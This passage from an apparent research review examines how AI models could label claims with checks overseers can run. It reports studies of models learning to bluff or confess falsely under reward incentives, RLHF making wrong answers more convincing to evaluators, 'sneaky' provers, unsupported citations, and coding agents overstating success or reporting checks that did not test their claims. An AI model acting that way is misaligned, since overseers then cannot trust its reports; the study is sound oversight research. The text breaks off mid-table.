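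If the judge believes admissions too readily, the model can earn the reward by confessing to things it didn't do. Some models already tend to confess falsely. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct falsely confessed to four traits it hadn't been trained to have, including inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a similar inequality by training small models under different rewards. In one task, the model read a Python function and had to say whether it was correct. If it answered "buggy", it had to give an input on which the function failed, and it earned *r* if a program confirmed the failure. If it answered "correct", it earned *b* with no check at all, because tests can't prove that a function always works. For a buggy function, honesty pays when

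*p* × *r* > *b*,

where *p* is the probability that the model's failing input works. One coding model started with a *p* of 0.735, so if a working input earns 1 point, an unchecked "correct" has to earn less than 0.735. Bottman and Oblomkov ran seven combinations of task and starting model, and in none of them did a run with *pr*/*b* above 1 end with the model mostly bluffing. Both coding models collapsed into bluffing at a ratio of 0.95.

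Just above the threshold, at 1.25, the coding models' honesty fell almost to zero before it began to recover. This happened because the other half of the training data was functions without bugs, and learning to call those "correct" made the models call buggy functions "correct" too.

On a logic task with the same structure, honesty recovered when the check was actually run. At a ratio of 0.95, it fell to between 6% and 48% in all four runs, then rose to between 68% and 85%. In four comparison runs, honest answers were rewarded at random, at a rate equal to the model's initial success rate, and honesty collapsed in all four. A real check gives more reward as the model gets better at producing valid evidence, and in these runs the model improved before bluffs had replaced its honest attempts. For check labels, this suggests that a model should learn to write working checks before developers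 offer it an easy alternative. Bottman and Oblomkov found that starting with a generous reward for checked answers and then cutting it kept models honest at ratios that failed when used from the start.

A very large reward caused the opposite error. At a ratio of 3, the two coding models called only 45% and 52% of the bug-free functions correct, down from 80% and 74% before this training. They got no reward for calling these functions buggy, but the habit spread from the functions where they did. Similarly, rewarding check labels too much could lead a model to invent checks for value judgements. Too small a reward would bring back the incentive to overuse the no-check label.

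The collapsed models on the logic task still had the information needed to answer honestly. After the collapse, a simple classifier fitted to the starting model's internal states could still rank a random pair of cases, one of each kind, in the right order 92% to 99% of the time. So the models had probably learned to bluff rather than forgotten how to do the task.

### What changes when readers see the label

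A confession can't reduce the reward for the answer, but an honest check label can, because it may lead the judge to reject the claim beside it. Suppose the model gains 1 point when a false claim is accepted and *w* points when a label is accepted. An honest label exposes the claim, so the model expects *hw*. A false label, if accepted, also saves the claim, so the model expects *f*(*w* + 1). Honesty pays only if

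*w* > *f* / (*h* − *f*).

If *h* is 0.9, the label must be worth more than 1.25 times the claim when *f* is 0.5, and more than 8 times the claim when *f* is 0.8. With a separate reward, any positive *w* would be enough in both cases.

During training, developers could keep the labels from affecting an answer's score by removing them before a judge scores it. But readers will see the labels once the model is in use, and if their ratings later become training data, training will again reward false labels that improve a report's rating.

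The label may also follow the answer because the model writes both at once. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, gave 100 logs to gpt-5.6-sol. In each log, an agent's second data query never returned, and the prompt asked a question that only the missing data could answer. The prompt also requested a structured record with a section where the model could list unresolved items or declare that there were none. When asked directly, the model had recognised the missing data in every log.

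In 70 of the 100 cases, the record falsely stated that nothing remained open, and the answer didn't mention the missing data either. In the other 30, both the record and the answer mentioned the missing data. The record therefore never revealed a gap that the answer had left out. An earlier run produced almost the same number of false statements.

Rocchia also tested matching logs in which the query did return, and in all 100 records the model correctly declared that nothing remained open. If an overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that data is missing, such a declaration should lower that estimate only to about 41%. This was a prompting experiment with one model and one scenario, and Rocchia designed the record format for his own tool. A model trained to write honest records might do better. Still, adding a field for problems doesn't ensure that a model will fill it in, even when the model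 can identify the problem.

One way to keep the honest report separate from the answer is to give it its own weights. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a reporter that is a small add-on to the model. The add-on is switched off while the model writes its answer, so training the add-on can't change the answer. A labeller of this kind could read the finished report and add the labels, but readers would still see the report and labels together.

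### Training a model to be easy to check

Developers can reward the answer itself for being easy to check, instead of rewarding a report about the answer. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with grade-school maths problems, using a large model as the prover and a much smaller one as the verifier.

1. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct from a mixture of right and wrong solutions.
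2. The prover trains in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
3. Solutions from both roles join the verifier's training data, and a new round begins.

Human contractors then had 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the researchers trained a prover only to get the right answer, its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable, and the contractors judged them less accurately. With the game, the contractors became faster and more accurate on helpful solutions from round to round. By the end, these solutions were about as easy to judge as the starting model's and were more often correct.

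The sneaky solutions also became harder for people to spot, according to a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. This suggests that developers could use a sneaky prover in the labelling scheme to produce false claims with plausible but useless checks, and train a judge to recognise them before other models learn to produce them. The game worked with a verifier that had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. It became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller than that, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds.

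Training models to be easy to check reduced their accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracy of Kirchner and colleagues' model at 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. They avoided this loss by training one model, the solver, to find the right answer and another, the translator, to rewrite the solution in a form that a small verifier could check. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the translated solutions got 56.9%. Their own version of the original game scored 22.3%. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

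A similar split might let a developer add check labels without making the report less accurate. But in Kim and Lee's theory, the translator earns reward for convincing the verifier of the solver's answer even when that answer is wrong. A labeller with the same incentive would look for a convincing check to put beside a false claim, and only a good verifier would stop it. Both versions of the game also need training problems with known answers, which are scarce for claims like the one about the fare cut.

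### Judges who can't see the evidence

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that ordinary feedback training could make wrong answers more convincing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model is trained with a reward that imitates people's judgements. The researchers used RLHF to train one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs, then gave evaluators 3 minutes to judge each answer and 10 minutes to judge each program. The table shows how often the evaluators accepted wrong output.

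| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward from general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks. The story model learned to back its wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence, such as statistics. Wrong programs often passed all the tests that evaluators wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed every such test but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, down from 58.3% for the starting model's program. The evaluators' tests had become low-severity checks, because training had favoured programs that did well on simple tests whether or not they worked on harder ones.

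Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the story experiment. The reward model never saw the story, so it could judge only how plausible an argument sounded. The model in training saw a shortened story, and for about 87% of questions the missing text contained what it needed to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model and let it reason step by step, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

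They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. When they restored the shortened stories but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly improved, but the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. The shortened stories therefore can't be the whole explanation for the original result. In the programming task, about 30% to 35% of the problem descriptions had also lost text, so that result may be exaggerated too.

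The original study is now weak evidence about normal feedback training, where the judge usually has access to the relevant material. It still applies to check labels that nobody follows up. A judge given the label "compare the operator's private accounts" but no access to those accounts is like a reward model that wasn't given the story, and it can reward the label only for how convincing it sounds.

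### Four ways to score a check label

These experiments suggest four basic ways for a developer to reward labels.

| Scoring method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One judge scores the answer and its labels together | Simple, and matches what readers see | A false label can earn reward for a false claim |
| A separate judge scores only the labels | Exposing a false claim costs the model nothing | The model keeps its reward for the false claim |
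| A person or program runs the check | Good wording can't change the result | A weak check passes most easily |
| An opponent looks for a better check | Discourages weak checks and unnecessary no-check labels | Works only if the opponent is good enough |

Joint scoring is the riskiest of these unless the judge runs at least some of the checks. The false word counts arose under a judge that had everything it needed to count the words but didn't count reliably.

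Barak and colleagues emphasise that a judge scoring confessions separately doesn't need to know the right answer, so OpenAI can add confessions to all its reinforcement learning instead of a few special exercises. A judge of check labels could similarly score whether each check would expose the claim if it were false. But the model would still earn its usual reward for a false claim, so this method would make errors easier to find without making them less common.

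Running the check gives more reliable scores, but the model can still gain by naming weak checks for claims it doubts. If a claim earns 1 point when its check passes and loses 1 when it fails, a false claim with the weak check from the earlier example scores 0.8 on average. Many checks are also too slow to run during training, so the developer would have to choose which to sample.

An opponent can remove the gain from giving false claims weak checks. A claim earns its point only if it passes every check. If the opponent finds a second, severe check half the time, and that check fails independently of the first, a false claim with a weak check passes about 49.5% of the time. Its expected score drops from 0.8 to about −0.01, while a true claim with a severe check still has an expected score of about 0.94. The opponent doesn't have to find a severe check every time, but if it finds one only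 a quarter of the time, the false claim still has an expected score of about 0.4.

*RLAC* (2025) describes a similar training method. A critic predicts where a writer model's output is most likely to fail, an external check tests that point, and the critic and the writer train against each other. The method did better than competing methods on factual writing and code, and it needed less checking. But the critic chooses the check, so the writer doesn't learn to name one itself.

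No published study appears to train a model on the whole scheme, in which the author of a text names a check for each claim or marks it as having none. Two systems come close. *DecomposeRL* (2026) trains a model to split a claim into parts, classify each part by type, such as causal or numerical, and ask questions that would verify it, but the model checks claims someone else wrote. *ProvenanceTrace* (2026) splits a model's output into claims and checks numerical ones more strictly than ordinary text, but only after the model has finished writing.

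To test directly whether deception moves into the labels, researchers would need reports in which they know which claims are false. They could train a model with a judge that reads every label but runs only some of the checks, then measure how severe the checks are for true and false claims separately. An average over all labels could hide weak checks on the false claims.

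## Experiments with people and models as checkers

In the earlier cost model, the times were invented and overseers always read the results of their checks correctly. Several research groups have timed people checking model output and counted the errors they missed. Most tested links, highlights or explanations rather than full check labels, but their results give some idea of how much time such aids save and how much they reduce accuracy.

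### Links from numbers to table cells

*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested one of the simplest check labels, a link from a value in the text to the table cell it came from. In their system, SymGen, the model writes a reference such as `visitor.city` wherever it needs a value from the table, and an ordinary program copies the value into the text. Three of the researchers checked the references in 20 summaries of basketball games and judged over 99% of them correct. A program that added references afterwards, by matching values in the text with values in the table, got at most 46% right, presumably because the same number appears in many cells.

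The researchers then asked 60 people to decide whether summaries agreed with the match statistics shown beside them. Each person judged two summaries with links and two without, and each summary had a 50% chance of containing an error. People took about 20% less time per summary with the links (1.98 minutes against 2.50). They were equally likely to find an error with or without the links, but felt slightly more confident with them (4.63 against 4.44 on a five-point scale).

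This saving is much smaller than the 58% in the cost model's example, where a label cut the time per claim from 6 minutes to 2.5. The table was already on the screen, so the links saved people little more than some scrolling. A link to the bus operator's trip counts would save more time if the reader otherwise had to search for them online.

A link can also point to the wrong cell. In one of the study's practice examples, the text said that Stephen Curry had scored 38 points. Hovering over the number showed that 38 was his team's three-point shooting percentage, and Curry had scored 37. A person who confirmed only that the number matched the linked cell would have accepted the sentence. MIT EECS's *Making it easier to verify an AI model's responses*, an article about SymGen, acknowledges that a human checker might not notice a wrong reference. It also suggests that users concentrate on the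 text without links, which would make this mistake easier to miss. People found the study's planted errors, which were all wrong references, as often with links as without, which is mildly reassuring.

### Faster checking that misses more errors

An aid can also save time by making people less careful. To detect this, researchers have to measure people's accuracy separately for cases where the model was right and where it was wrong.

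In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues had 80 crowdworkers judge claims that other people had written to fool fact-checkers. Half of the claims were false. One group read ChatGPT's verdict on each claim and its explanation, and another read the ten Wikipedia passages on which ChatGPT had based the explanation. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged a model's answers to arithmetic and reading questions. One group saw answers with highlights marking the facts from the question that the model had used, and the other saw the same answers without highlights.

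| What people saw | Time per item | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's explanation | 1.01 minutes | 87% | 35% |
| Wikipedia passages | 2.53 minutes | 79% | 54% |
| Answer with highlights | 47 seconds | 84% | 55% |
| Answer without highlights | 62 seconds | 79% | 72% |

Overall, people were about as accurate with the explanations (74%) as with the passages (73%), so an average would have hidden the problem. On the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, people who saw neither were right 49% of the time, more often than people who read its explanations. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time, so people who read its explanations would have done slightly better by accepting every verdict.

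*HoT* argues that highlights are still useful in practice because models are usually right. By its figures, highlights raise overall accuracy when the model is right more than about 75% of the time. But this gain comes entirely from fewer false alarms, and an overseer checking a reliable model mainly needs help finding its rare mistakes. At the speeds in the table, a person could judge 76 highlighted answers or 58 plain ones in an hour. If one answer in 20 is wrong, they would catch about 2.1 wrong answers either way, but they would approve 1.7 with highlights and 0.8 without. SymGen's links didn't reduce accuracy, so at the measured speeds they would let a person find about 26% more errors per hour. Accuracy varied a lot between students, so the exact effect of highlights is uncertain.

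Si and colleagues also gave people two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false. This made people less likely to follow a wrong explanation, but they were no more accurate than those who read the passages. One problem is that a model told to refute a claim will produce a refutation even if the claim is true. Asked to refute the true claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that Neptune has more than 13 moons, ChatGPT argued that proposals for future missions showed that more than one had visited. It added that Neptune's 14 known moons contradicted the claim of more than 13. A model that has to attach a refuting check to every claim could write equally poor checks.

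### Explanations that allow verification

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. In the paper's main example, an AI says that a maze has a route to the exit and draws it. Tracing the route takes far less time than solving the maze, so the person can accept the AI's correct answers and work on the rest. Highlighting the words that led an AI to call a film review positive has no such benefit, because the AI may have picked out genuine praise and missed the reviewer's conclusion.

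Fok and Weld reviewed 29 tasks from earlier studies to see when a person and an AI together did better than either alone. In five tasks, the AI's explanation let people verify its answer, and the pair did better in all five. The pair did better in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it also did so when the AI gave just a recommendation and a confidence score. Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the studies were published, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

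Even a poor model can help if people can reliably check its answers. In one example, an AI labels only 10% of images correctly, but a person can always tell from its explanation whether a label is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone reaches 82% by accepting the AI's correct labels and labelling the other images without help.

The maze example also shows two limits. First, a drawn path that runs through a wall proves that the AI's argument is wrong, but there may still be another way out. Similarly, the fare-cut claim can still be true if a comparison between bus routes fails. Second, some questions require comparing several options. If the question is which of three exits is closest, Fok and Weld expect that a path to the recommended exit won't help much and that people will need the shortest paths to all three. A label on the fare-cut claim that points only to the discounted routes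 would have the same problem.

The checker also needs enough knowledge to recognise a right answer. An analyst who knows what makes two bus routes comparable could use a label that most passengers wouldn't understand. Fok and Weld consider verifiability more important than faithfulness for a single decision.

### A score for whether justifications expose errors

Zhu and colleagues call this property *error verifiability* and propose a way to measure it. A judge first sees only a question and an answer, and says whether the answer is correct. The judge then makes the same decision with the model's justification in view. Each answer falls into one of four cases, depending on whether it is right and whether the first verdict was correct. The score is the average of the judge's accuracy in the four cases, each with equal weight:

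*v*<sub>bal</sub> = ¼ (*v*<sub>1</sub> + *v*<sub>2</sub> + *v*<sub>3</sub> + *v*<sub>4</sub>).

The equal weights prevent a judge from scoring well by accepting everything a good model says. If the model is right 90% of the time, that judge is 90% accurate but gets a balanced score of only 0.5. The table gives the scores of one small model, Tulu3.1-8B, on grade-school maths. The first score column gives results after the model had learned from example answers, and the second gives results after preference training, which teaches a model to write the kind of answer that raters prefer.

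| Answer | First verdict, without the justification | After example answers | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted | 0.717 | 0.602 |
| Wrong | Rejected | 0.872 | 0.824 |
| Right | Rejected | 0.872 | 0.889 |
| Right | Accepted | 0.955 | 0.977 |
| Average | | 0.854 | 0.823 |

The biggest drop is in the first row, where the judge had accepted a wrong answer and needed the justification to reveal the mistake. Zhu and colleagues suspect that preference training made the reasoning behind wrong answers more fluent and removed signs of error.

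The drop has another possible explanation. The model's accuracy rose from 66% to 82% over the same stage, so the questions it still got wrong were probably harder, both for it and for the judge. Sorting answers by the first verdict only partly controls for this. The drop was also much smaller or absent on the other benchmarks. On a test of general knowledge, the score for the same case rose slightly, from 0.286 to 0.299.

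The same caution applies to the comparison between models. On grade-school maths, three small models scored between 0.760 and 0.804, while four more accurate models scored between 0.569 and 0.653. But the more accurate models made few mistakes, so there is little data on their wrong answers, and one of them, Llama 4 Maverick, had the highest score of all seven on competition maths. The results don't show that better models inevitably become harder to check, but they also give no reason to expect that greater accuracy alone will make checking easier.

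All of these scores come from language model judges, which could reason for up to 256 tokens (word fragments) before the first verdict but had to give the second immediately. A justification could therefore look harmful partly because the judge could not reason before the second verdict. In a separate comparison on 40 answers to competition problems, model judges that could reason both times were right 85.0% of the time without justifications and 90.8% with them.

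The 19 students mentioned earlier judged answers from the same set of 40, ten from each case, without scratch paper, calculators or web searches. Each student judged eight answers with justifications and eight without. That makes 152 judgements in each condition, so the small drop in their accuracy with justifications is about four judgements.

### Why rewording did not help

Zhu and colleagues tried to improve the justifications without changing the answers. They rewrote the justifications as numbered steps, in a more formal style or in simpler language. These changes lowered the balanced score on grade-school maths for all three small models and had small, mixed effects elsewhere. They also rewrote a model's least confident answers to sound uncertain. Making every answer sound uncertain, or none of them, usually worked about as well, because the models' confidence was often a poor guide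 to whether their answers were wrong.

Two methods that added new information did better. For maths, the rewriting model compared the answer with several other attempts at the same question and pointed out where they disagreed. This raised the balanced score by between 0.024 and 0.083. Different attempts often contain different mistakes, so the judge can look for errors where they disagree. The method didn't work reliably on factual questions, perhaps because the model lacked the information needed to identify the right version.

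For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim in the justification and marked it as correct, incorrect or impossible to verify. The rewritten text included visible notes on the doubtful claims, and the score rose by 0.026 to 0.086. Some of this gain may have come from judges deferring to the stronger model. Even with the notes, judges missed many errors. On general knowledge, they caught about 51% of one small model's wrong answers in the hardest case, up from 29% without the notes.

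A check label contains even less outside information than these notes, since it only indicates where the overseer can find some. If nobody runs the check, the label just rewords the claim, and these results suggest that it won't expose errors.

Wording and layout may matter more to people than to model judges. Zhu and colleagues cite *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) as evidence that a more readable format helps people find errors. However, nine of the ten answers in that experiment were wrong, so that a short session could cover nine types of error. Anyone who rejected every answer would have been right 90% of the time, so the experiment can't show how often a format leads people to reject correct answers.

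### What citations do to trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, measured how citations affect trust when most readers don't check them. Each of 303 participants asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. They saw zero, one or five citations. The citations were post-rationalised by design, because ChatGPT wrote the answer first and a search engine then looked for related pages. For some participants, the researchers replaced these pages with random ones from other people's questions.

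Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. Trust was lower with random citations than with relevant ones, but still about 0.13 points higher than with no citations in the paper's regression. The paper concludes that even random citations raise trust, but the 0.13-point difference could be due to chance.

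Participants could hover over a citation to see the page's address, but did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations. They checked more often when they trusted an answer less. This correlation would arise if people were more likely to check answers they already doubted. When people checked random citations, they trusted the answer about as much as one with no citations (7.55 against 7.73, not a significant difference). They didn't trust the chatbot's later answers any less.

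In this experiment, the chatbot lost very little trust when a citation was irrelevant, even if someone looked at it. Training a model on ratings like these would give it some reward for adding a citation to every answer and almost none for making the citation relevant. The study didn't measure whether the answers were correct, so the added trust may sometimes have been deserved.

### Checks written by a model

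None of the experiments so far gave people a check that could refute the model's claim. Research on programming comes closer, because models often write tests for code. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) describes TiCoder, a system that shows users tests written by a model and asks them whether each expected result is right. It then removes code suggestions that conflict with their answers. The average score for judging code correctly was 0.40 without TiCoder, 0.84 with one version of it, and 0.64 with another.

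This is the most encouraging result for the proposal, but the study was small, and the users knew what the program was supposed to do, so they could often recognise a wrong result immediately. An overseer reading the bus report doesn't already know how many trips people took. Also, a user who gave the wrong answer about a test would no longer see any correct program, and one participant out of five made this mistake on one of the tests.

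*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) comes close to measuring how well people can confirm that a check is sound, the step called *v* in the cost model. An assertion is a line of code stating something that should be true when the program runs, such as that a list is in order. In an experiment with 86 Python programmers, the odds of a correct judgement were 2.94 times as high for correct assertions as for incorrect ones. If programmers recognised 87% of the correct assertions, for example, they would have recognised about 70% of the incorrect ones. Poor explanations lowered accuracy and raised confidence.

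A weak check, such as whether trips rose after the fare cut, may be harder to spot than an incorrect one, because everything in it can be true. The cost model assumed that the overseer would always recognise weak checks. If the overseer misses even a third of them, a model trying to get false claims accepted will often succeed.

A model can also write weak checks by accident. *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024) found that when models were shown faulty code, the tests they wrote were more likely to pass that code. The faulty code seems to have misled the models about what the program should do. Code they had written themselves appeared to mislead them less, which is encouraging for training models to name checks for their own claims. These were models of GPT-4's generation, so developers would need to repeat the test on current ones. One precaution is to have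 a second model write a check from the question before it sees the answer.

Telling people what to test, instead of writing the tests for them, seems to make them more careful but slower. In *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* (2026), some of 18 novice programmers used TestCompass, a tutor that recommended what to test. They spent longer on their tests than those who used a general-purpose AI assistant, and were more likely to run them and inspect the results. But their test suites were smaller and generally covered less of the code, and they had trouble working out what result to expect. That difficulty supports labels that include the result that would refute the claim, such as "False if either figure differs", as well as where to look.

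Some of these checks don't need a person. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) proposes that models state their intermediate claims so that programs that need little compute can test them while the model is still writing. Such a program can't check whether the solution addresses the right problem, and it can reject a true claim if it isn't given the assumptions behind it. For example, it might reject √(*x*²) = *x* because the equation fails when *x* is −2, even though it is correct in a problem where *x* is a length. The paper suggests that future models could state their assumptions and separate checkable claims from steps that need broader interpretation. Training models to do this would be close to training them to write check labels.

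Nobody seems to have tested whether people catch more errors in a text when a model gives them, for each claim, its own check that could refute the claim. The second experiment in *Confirmation bias* (2025) has the closest design. All participants read a model's argument and could search for outside sources. One group also received questions from the same model that could in theory help them find out, with enough research, whether the argument was accurate. A check label would go further because it would apply to a single claim and include the result that would refute it.

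A test of the full proposal could use the same design with check labels in place of the questions. It would need to put weak checks on some of the false claims, because people who see only good checks never have to distinguish them from weak ones. It should also record how long people spend deciding whether to trust each check, since none of these experiments timed that step separately.

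## Records of deployed systems that cite sources and report their own checks

Two rough forms of check label are already in wide use. AI assistants cite sources for their answers, and coding agents report which tests passed when they finish a job. Researchers and journalists have compared these labels with the underlying sources and logs. Because the errors in these records were not planted, their total number is unknown, and an audit can count only those that someone found.

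### Citations in answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC organised one of the largest audits of this kind, reported in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of four assistants 30 questions, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" They asked each assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. The broadcasters' journalists then judged 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing and three other qualities. The table shows the share of answers in which they found a significant problem.

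| Assistant | Problem with sourcing | Problem of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 76% |
| ChatGPT | 24% | 36% |
| Copilot | 15% | 37% |
| Perplexity | 15% | 30% |
| All four | 31% | 45% |

The 31% average is the share of answers with sourcing problems, not the share of citations that were wrong. These problems include sources that didn't support a claim, missing sources, and statements about sources that were incorrect or impossible to verify. Gemini raises the average a lot, and the other three systems had sourcing problems in about 18% of answers.

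ChatGPT gave the Swiss broadcaster SRF a detailed answer about China's exports, but many of its figures appeared in neither of the sources it cited. Perplexity attributed a quotation about a strike in Birmingham to a council spokesperson, but the BBC could not find those words in the cited article or anywhere else. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT produced plausible links to pages that didn't exist. The Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that give an impression of research but don't support the claim.

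An invented link is the easiest of these to catch, because it fails as soon as someone opens it. Checking the export figures takes as long as reading the sources. Irrelevant sources add to the work. In an answer for the Belgian broadcaster VRT about renaming the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine articles but referred to only three, and one of the others was about a mumps outbreak in 2012.

Some answers also contained false reports of a search. Perplexity told the Portuguese broadcaster RTP that it had no information on why people hate Tesla, and ChatGPT told Germany's ZDF the same about the World Cup. Each broadcaster had covered the subject in question. Perplexity also found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about Elon Musk making a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not made one. Jülich's certificates would rule out inferring from missing evidence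 that something did not happen.

The broadcasters are not neutral, since they want AI companies to treat their work better. Asking for one broadcaster's material may also have caused faults that an ordinary question wouldn't. But the journalists knew their own coverage well, which helps in spotting false attributions. They judged whether the sources supported the claims, but didn't test whether the assistants had relied on those sources. Testing that requires an intervention, such as planting words in another passage.

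The figures are also old, and current assistants may well do better. Among the answers that the BBC judged, the share with a significant problem of any kind had already fallen from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 results in July 2026, when the EBU called for AI companies to be accountable for the accuracy of news answers.

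### How often readers open the sources

A bad citation does less harm if readers open it. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 33% of people who had seen AI answers in search results said they always or often clicked the links, and 37% said they sometimes did.

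In the institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, 42% of people who use chatbots for news always or often click through to original sources, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* gives the figure as 4% of all respondents in 27 markets, compared with 19% for search engines. The two chatbot figures are consistent because about 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, and 42% of 10% is roughly 4%.

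People may overstate how often they check citations. In Ding and colleagues' trust experiment, participants hovered over a citation in about one in ten of the answers that had citations. PPC Land's *News sites are dying social media and chatbots are eating the audience* reports that chatbot users who click do so mainly to verify information or to learn about the publication.

If one of an answer's eight links is bad, and a quarter of readers each open one link at random, about 3% of readers will open the bad one. That would be enough for a newspaper article with thousands of readers, because a few complaints can lead to a correction that everyone sees. But a chatbot writes a new answer for each person, so a reader who finds the fault usually has no way to warn anyone else who received the same claim.

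### What coding agents report about their work

A coding agent edits files and runs commands, often for a long time, and its final report may be all that the user reads. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied such reports in SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations from public software projects whose developers had agreed to logging. They call a claim unfaithful if the agent's own log contradicts it or doesn't establish it. (This has nothing to do with whether a citation is faithful.)

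To learn what such claims look like, the researchers collected cases in which a user challenged a statement and the agent admitted it was wrong or unsupported. Models sometimes confess to things they didn't do, so an admission alone would be weak evidence. The researchers also compared each of the 395 claims with the log, which contained enough information to classify 339 of them. Some claims fit more than one type.

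| Type | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", after sending the changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | 14 pending tasks, when the folder listed 10 |
| Faulty explanation | 12.4% | One audio component named as the cause of silence, with no test that isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | A fix "deployed and healthy", when the healthy version was the old one |

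These shares cover only the errors that users noticed and agents admitted. Users probably notice overstated success more easily than other types of error, because they try the program and it fails. If an agent reports a check it never ran on code that happens to work, the user may never find out.

In many of these cases, the agent had run real checks. One agent was repairing a plugin that hung when the user started it. The agent tested the plugin with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program, and the test passed in 19 milliseconds. The agent then assured the user that the plugin should start normally, but it still hung when the user tried again. The test had low severity for a claim about the real program, because it could pass even if the plugin hung there.

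Another agent ran a linter, a program that looks for faults in code, and filtered the output to lines containing "Checked". The remaining line showed how many files the linter had checked and that it had applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", but the linter can print the same line when it has found errors, and a later run did find one. These agents ran real checks but claimed something the checks didn't test. That is harder to notice than a claim made without any check, which is probably how the false "(12)" word counts in OpenAI's experiment were produced.

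Yang and colleagues also drew a separate random sample to see how common such claims are. Of 435 work reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. This sample is a much better guide to frequency than the first collection. Some of the unfaithful claims may still have been true, since a claim counts as unfaithful if it goes beyond what the log establishes. The developers were early adopters working on public code, and the researchers don't present the figure as a rate for coding agents in general.

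In the first collection, sorting out a false report took a median of three further messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent activity, which excludes the time the user spent reading and thinking.

### Finding false claims with the log

The researchers then built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the log. Its instructions are based on the types in the table, and it doesn't see the user's later complaints. For the baseline, they gave the same model the same log and a simple request to find unfaithful claims.

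| Method | Unfaithful claims it caught | Share of its alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Simple request | 59.7% | 78.8% |
| FaithDetector | 87.0% | 90.9% |

The test covered 2,356 claims, and the published error rates imply that about a fifth of them were unfaithful. In a batch of 100 claims, about 20 of them unfaithful, FaithDetector would catch about 18 of the unfaithful claims and wrongly flag 2 faithful ones. The simple request would catch 12 and wrongly flag 3. Yang and colleagues warn that their annotations may share some of the detector's errors, which would make its results look better than they are.

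In one false alarm, FaithDetector flagged an agent's claim that an installation command had created a certain file, because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards. But the log showed that the file was missing beforehand and that the command, which normally creates it, had succeeded. A developer who penalised such claims would train agents to run pointless checks.

For the plugin, Yang and colleagues suggest reporting that the test with the mock client finished in 19 milliseconds and adding, "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked." The added sentence is close to a check label because it names the check that could still refute the claim. Yang and colleagues haven't tested whether such wording changes what users do.

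They also propose a way to evaluate reporting. An evaluator would hold the agent's work fixed and compare a report that overstates it, one that describes it accurately and one that hedges everything. All three would get the same credit for the work, but only the accurate report would score high on reporting. Without the hedged report, an agent could score well by leaving claims out, much as a model can by overusing the no-check label.

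### Reports that claim completion

In *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), models had to build, extend or improve AI agents for a customer who described what the agent should do. The researchers compared each of the 61 final reports from the building and improving tasks with the model's actions, the files it delivered and the feedback it received.

| What the report claimed | Reports | Contradicted by the record |
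|---|---|---|
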